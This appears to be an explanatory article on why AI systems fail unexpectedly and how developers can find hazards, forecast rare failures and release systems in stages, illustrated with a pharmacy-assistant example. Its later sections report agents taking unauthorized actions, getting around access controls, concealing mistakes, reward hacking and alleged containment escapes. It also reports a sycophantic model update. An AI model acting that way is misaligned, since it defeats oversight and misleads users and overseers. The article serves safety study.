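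Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, which rewarded only correct answers, then raised the model's accuracy on those questions from 40 to 63 percent. On the same questions labeled B, accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero. The model could still answer them, but training had made it almost always respond as Alice. In a version with years as labels, a model trained on questions labeled 2025 did badly on those labeled 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 questions didn't improve its results for 2027, so a developer who retrained it on each year's failures would still have a model that did badly the next year.

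Because the team built the condition in, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. Asking the same question under both labels would expose the failure immediately. Ordinary use has no such label, so developers have to guess which differences between settings affect the system's behavior.

### Small changes to a question

Rewording a question is the easiest change to test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They ran each question six times on 18 models and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

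| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. If their errors had been scattered at random, the average would have been about 60 percent. The actual average was higher because a model tended to fail repeatedly on the same few questions.

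Repeating a question would have revealed part of the problem in advance. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. The other half came from questions it got wrong every time, which a developer would discover only by trying that version. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. In those cases, someone who had tested a single version at random would have had a 75 percent chance of missing the failure.

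These figures don't show that models are less consistent than people. Four people tried the original question in each set, and all four were right on only 63 percent of these questions, even though Kelly and colleagues had already discarded any that fewer than three people solved. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture.

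### Long conversations and feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs. Chatbot conversations are feedback loops because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, giving them the instructions for a task either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. According to *SeDT* (2026), which summarizes the results, the models' best attempts got only 16 percent worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts grew by 112 percent. Once a model had made a mistake, it generally didn't recover.

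Small errors add up over a conversation when a model doesn't recover from them. Suppose a model goes wrong in 5 percent of its replies and never corrects itself. After 20 replies, only 36 percent of conversations would still be on track. If a second model went wrong equally often but had a 50 percent chance of correcting the mistake in each later reply, about 91 percent would be on track. Both models would score 95 percent on a test of single replies.

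Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. They recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the conversation as one complete instruction. This supports their explanation, but users without this tool still get worse answers.

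The effect also appears on medical questions. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, presented the answer choices over several turns instead of all at once. Some of the 17 models first declined to answer, then switched to a suggested answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

Safety training can also weaken in long conversations. In August 2025, after a couple alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had assisted in their 16-year-old son's suicide, OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The research on simulated conversations, which had appeared three months earlier, covered ordinary tasks rather than safety, but it was a reason to test whether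 safeguards held up over many turns.

Researchers have since built such tests. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a requirement, which a single-reply test would miss. Those conversations have at most five turns. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses much longer exchanges from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots. It found that newer and larger models were not consistently better.

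A model's activations may also provide a warning sign. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations in three open-weight models and found that they drifted away from the usual assistant character during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. However, other models played the users, and drift in activations is not itself harm. In May 2026, OpenAI still called it a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognize risk that becomes clear only over time.

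### Updates to a working product

A slower feedback loop runs through training. Users rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train the next version, which users then rate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the new reward probably weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

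Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company still released it because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect sycophancy, since people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. This explanation is provisional because OpenAI published no measurement of how much each change contributed. Testing the model with all the changes combined on conversations where the user is wrong would probably have caught the problem.

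Updates to the software around a model can also cause surprises. In spring 2026, some users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which closely fits the pattern of a system that works only under a certain condition. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. A test that left a session idle for more than an hour and then continued it for several turns could have exposed the bug.

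In another change, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. The instruction passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, it found that this one had lowered performance by 3 percent on one test. Users' complaints were the earliest warning, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation because the three changes had affected different users at different times.

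### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on a task together, but they usually test a model's safety with one agent and one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and savings.

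Programs written by teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents running the same model. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, that means missing about 16 more. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the model's teams were only 3 points less safe than its single agents, the smallest gap of the five models tested. The result on the news task therefore did not predict the result on sepsis detection.

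Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The project manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the job, and they often didn't test the finished program or fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. That gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on the news task.

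Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification plus a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. With both in place, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task and came within a few points of them on the news task for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The study covers only Claude models, on tasks where earlier research had already found a gap. That research was one warning, and the agents' logs would have been another, because they showed that nobody had tested the finished program.

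*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. Across 77 scenarios in which users shared a limited resource, the teams produced worse overall results in all four settings.

| Shared resource | What went wrong in teams | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Many agents never acted, and nobody put the most valuable jobs first | An extra agent that directed the others |
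| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Agents didn't put the most valuable changes first | Telling agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Agents offered urgent patients a later date or other advice | Instructions to book a same-day visit |
| Group orders and bookings | Agents checked out before reading messages from others | Software that blocked checkout until they had read them |

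On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. Larger teams did worse partly because fewer members took part. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. A developer could see this warning sign in a small trial by adding agents gradually.

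The remedies didn't transfer well between settings. Putting one agent in charge of checkout rescued failed group orders about as often as trying again. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time when agents could share only patient notes and the calendar, but only about 70 percent when they could also message one another. Paliskara and colleagues raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95 percent with better instructions.

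Copies of one model can also fail as a group because they respond to the same information in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. They could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. If all nine see the same record of past successes and choose the first, the second goes unused. Groups left capacity unused after seeing a shared record, and giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether they all received the same number or different ones, but the groups' results differed markedly. Testing these agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference, so developers have to count how many jobs the whole group completes.

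## Using known causes to manage risk before and after release

Developers can't test every combination of score, training data and setting, but known causes of unexpected effects can help them decide where to look first. They can list the hazards that those causes make likely, predict what will happen, and test the predictions. They can then release the system gradually, watch for hazards they missed, and revise the list.

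Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant that answers customers' messages, orders prescription refills, and hands a conversation to a pharmacist when necessary. The chain fine-tunes an open-weight model on old conversations between customers and staff. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding every conversation the assistant finishes without a pharmacist's help.

### Listing the hazards

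Safety engineers can draw up such a list using methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which they use for aircraft, cars and railways. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces STPA to an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages. The pharmacy chain could apply them like this:

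1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people involved consider unacceptable, such as a medicine harming a customer. A hazard is a condition that will lead to a loss if the circumstances are bad enough. One hazard here is that a customer with signs of a dangerous reaction is dealing only with the assistant. Reversing the hazard gives a safety rule, that such a customer must reach a pharmacist.
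2. Map the controls. The team draws who can direct whom, and what information comes back. The assistant places orders, pharmacists can overrule it, and a manager can switch it off.
3. Find the unsafe actions. For each action on the map, the team asks how it could lead to a hazard.
4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about.

The map already shows that nobody sees the conversations the assistant should have handed to a pharmacist but didn't. Pharmacists see only the conversations it hands over, and the manager sees only customer ratings and totals.

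In the third stage, the team considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For handing a conversation to a pharmacist, they might be:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | A customer reports swollen lips after taking a new tablet, and the assistant carries on alone |
| It happens and creates a hazard | The assistant hands over so many routine questions that urgent customers have to wait |
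| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant orders more of the tablets before handing over |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The assistant takes the conversation back before the pharmacist has finished |

Known causes become useful in the fourth stage. The assistant might keep an urgent case because its reward, an imperfect proxy, favors finishing alone. Fine-tuning on the old conversations might have weakened the caution the original developer trained into the model. The customer might mention the symptom late in a long conversation, although the team tested only single messages.

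Google has published a pilot study that applied STPA to the reliability of its own services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but that estimate was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software. Mylius notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

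STPA is harder to apply where people disagree about what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that an airplane shouldn't crash, but *From Silos to Systems* points out that there is often no such agreement about AI. If a customer asks for a refill two weeks early, one pharmacist might think the customer is planning ahead for a trip, while another might suspect misuse. STPA can't settle which view is right, so the chain has to decide before anyone can test the assistant's behavior.

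### Writing down predictions

Once the team has listed suspected causes, it can turn each one into a prediction and record it before training. People can explain almost any outcome after seeing it, so only a prediction written beforehand shows whether they understood the cause. The numbers below are invented.

| Suspected cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing without a pharmacist | Handovers of urgent cases will fall by at least 10 percentage points during reinforcement learning | Send the same 500 urgent messages to every checkpoint |
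| Fine-tuning on old conversations | The assistant will give risky advice about doses at least twice as often as the original model | Ask both models the same questions |
| Long conversations | The assistant will miss a symptom more often in the twentieth message than in the first | Put the same symptom early in some conversations and late in others |

The team should also decide in advance what it will do about each result. If handovers do fall by 10 points, for example, it might change the reward and train again. Likewise, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers of the most capable models set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) advises doing risk management work before the final training run, when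 it is less of a burden.

OpenAI published such an expectation in 2026, when it said that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, reports that further tests led the company to conclude that the model did reach that level, which requires stronger safeguards.

This is a weak test of forecasting ability, because "might" would have been true whatever happened. A probability would have been more informative. If a team makes many predictions and gives each an 80 percent chance, outsiders can check whether about 80 percent of them come true. The warning was still useful for planning, because OpenAI had defined the threshold beforehand.

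### What a clean test proves

Suppose the team sends the finished assistant 1,000 urgent messages and it hands over every one. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.3 percent, 1,000 tests would all pass less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. For n tests without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n.

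| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The last column gives the number of failures that the tests can't rule out. The real number may be far lower, or even zero.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the team wrote 100 urgent messages and reworded each one ten times, the assistant may handle all ten versions of a message the same way. In that case, the 1,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound rises to about 3 percent.

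The tests must also resemble real use. The chain's staff will probably write test messages that name symptoms clearly, while a frightened customer may write "feel weird since the new pills". Even if the system handles a thousand staff messages correctly, its failure rate on customers' messages could still be high.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Pass-or-fail tests discard some useful information, because an assistant that answers a question safely once might still have a 1 percent chance of answering it dangerously each time someone asks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced yet. They note that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

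Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know whether its assistant will ever tell a customer to take a double dose after missing one. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a set of realistic questions and estimate, for each one, the probability p that the assistant gives the bad advice. The team can do this by asking the question many times. If it is looking for one exact sentence, it can calculate the probability directly from the model.
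2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Higher probabilities give higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a larger number of questions.

The line has the form

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one question in n reaches, and a and b are fitted constants. Extreme value theory suggests that many distributions have tails of roughly this shape.

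With invented constants of a = −5.68 and b = −15.58, the formula gives:

| Number of questions n | Chance of bad advice on the riskiest question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

A team that had asked 1,000 different questions once each would probably have seen no bad advice. But according to the forecast, 100,000 questions will probably include one that draws the bad advice about one in every eight times it is asked.

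Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get Claude models to reveal how to make dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. Forecasts of misuse that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time.

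A factor of ten is already a wide margin, and some errors were much larger. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), but most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

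Small risks add up, so the riskiest question isn't the only concern. If 100,000 customers each ask a question that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing bad advice, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets it. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and found that it can be high even when no single question is very dangerous.

A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used a related formula. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For instance, if 99.9 percent of queries are at or below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 exceeds it is 63 percent. The study tested this on 7,725 queries, using 30 percent to predict the risk in the rest, and reports reliable results. That was a much easier forecast, since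 the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one.

These methods still need test questions that resemble real ones, and the team using them must know which behavior to look for. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they made forecasts only for sets up to a thousand times larger than the one they had tested. They think forecasts for larger sets should work, but nobody has generated the billions of queries needed to check.

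### Releasing in stages

A gradual release tests the assistant on real customers while limiting how many of them a fault can harm. The chain might first have the assistant draft replies in 1,000 conversations, for pharmacists to correct and send. The assistant could then reply directly to customers at one shop, where a pharmacist would read each of the 10,000 conversations on the day it happened. The chain would introduce the assistant everywhere, for a million conversations a month, only after these two stages.

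Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 5,000. The first stage has an 18 percent chance of revealing it. The second has an 86 percent chance, and about two failures would be expected during that stage. Without either stage, the chain could have expected about 200 failures in the first month.

These figures assume that somebody recognizes every failure. If the pharmacist notices only half of them, the second stage's chance of revealing the fault falls to 63 percent. The first stage can't show how the assistant behaves when a long conversation starts to go wrong, because a pharmacist corrects every draft and the assistant never has to continue from its own mistake.

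Before each stage, the chain could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The one for the second stage might argue that the assistant is safe enough for one shop because urgent customers almost always reach a pharmacist, and because someone notices the same day when they don't. Test results would support the first claim. To check the second, the team could plant some failed handovers among the conversations and count how many the pharmacist finds.

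Writing out the argument helps a reviewer challenge it, for example by pointing out that the tests contained no long conversations, or that a same-day check is too slow for a severe allergic reaction. A safety case also depends on the list of hazards it is based on. Mylius argues that a developer who hasn't looked for hazards systematically can't be highly confident that the case covers every significant risk.

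### How OpenAI does it

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

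OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's current practice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next of three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the most important protections at each stage.

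| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | Real work, with access to the internet and company systems | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Wide use by people and organizations | The model's training, filters, and investigations after the fact |

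OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect misbehavior. Some of these tests replay records of earlier programming work. Before public release, staff review the alerts from employees' use, and outsiders test the most capable models.

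These reviews have led OpenAI to hold back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit, cites court testimony that the nonprofit's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

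OpenAI strengthened its procedures after the Hugging Face incident in July, which happened during internal testing. A staged release offers little protection against that kind of accident, because the harm happens before the first release. For the most capable models, the list of hazards therefore has to cover training and testing as well as release.

### Reporting what went wrong

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents took unauthorized actions. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most dated from May or June, and the company took months to notice or disclose them. Some agents got around access controls or used other people's resources, and others concealed mistakes.

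At least some of this fits a known cause. In one case, the automated grader marked some answers obtained through misconduct as correct. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that earlier training might have rewarded successful cheating in the same way, making cheating more likely in July. A hazard list based on earlier cases of reward hacking could have included agents breaking rules to finish a task, though probably not the methods they used.

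OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected safety incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases can take longer. The industry has no shared standard for such reports, and a publication deadline doesn't help while an incident remains undetected.

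Nineteen is also a count of published cases, so nobody can use it to calculate how often agents misbehave. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. The two figures may measure different things, since some of the published cases involved no escape. To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the agents had attempted.

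The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is one side's case in a lawsuit. OpenAI's alignment researcher Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could change some things internally.

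### Causes that nobody listed

The main objection to hazard lists is that they contain only hazards somebody has already thought of. A list would probably not have included the nineteenth-century answers that a model gave after training on old bird names. A long list may even do harm if managers come to believe that they have covered everything.

Hazard analysis partly addresses unknown causes, because it starts from a harm and works back to its causes. For example, a customer with a dangerous reaction must reach a pharmacist, whatever makes the assistant fail. The pharmacy chain could enforce this rule with a separate program that looks for alarming symptoms and alerts a pharmacist, even if nobody knows why the assistant missed them. This protects against unknown causes of a known harm, but not against a harm that nobody has imagined.

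Monitoring and reversible release are meant for the risks that remain. *Hold AI to a Higher Standard*, by the American nonprofit MITRE, recommends assuming that an AI system will fail and planning how to prevent, limit and recover from the damage. The pharmacy chain could hold every refill order for two hours, cap the assistant's hourly orders, and keep enough staff to answer messages without it.

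Pharmacists should also read a random sample of conversations to find unknown problems, since an automatic alarm detects only what it was designed to detect. Reading 300 a week would very probably reveal a problem that affects one conversation in 100, but one that affects one in 10,000 would take 33 weeks on average to appear.

OpenAI's experience shows how much this answer depends on speed. California says in its complaint that the company learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. When a research model gained limited internet access on September 20, monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes after that. But according to 日本時事新聞, it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and an alert about internet access pauses the work automatically.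 For other problems, deciding to give the order may still be the slowest step.

Reversibility has limits too. The chain can cancel an order during the two-hour hold, but it can't undo bad advice that a customer has already followed. Where a mistake could do permanent harm, the chain has a strong reason to require a pharmacist's approval beforehand, even if thousands of tests have turned up no errors.

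Suppose the team finds in its weekly sample that some customers are asking about medicines for their pets, and the assistant has been giving them human doses. None of the known causes would have led the team to expect these questions. The chain can send all questions about animals to a pharmacist that day. It can then add the hazard to its list, write new predictions, and try the revised assistant at one shop before using it everywhere again.
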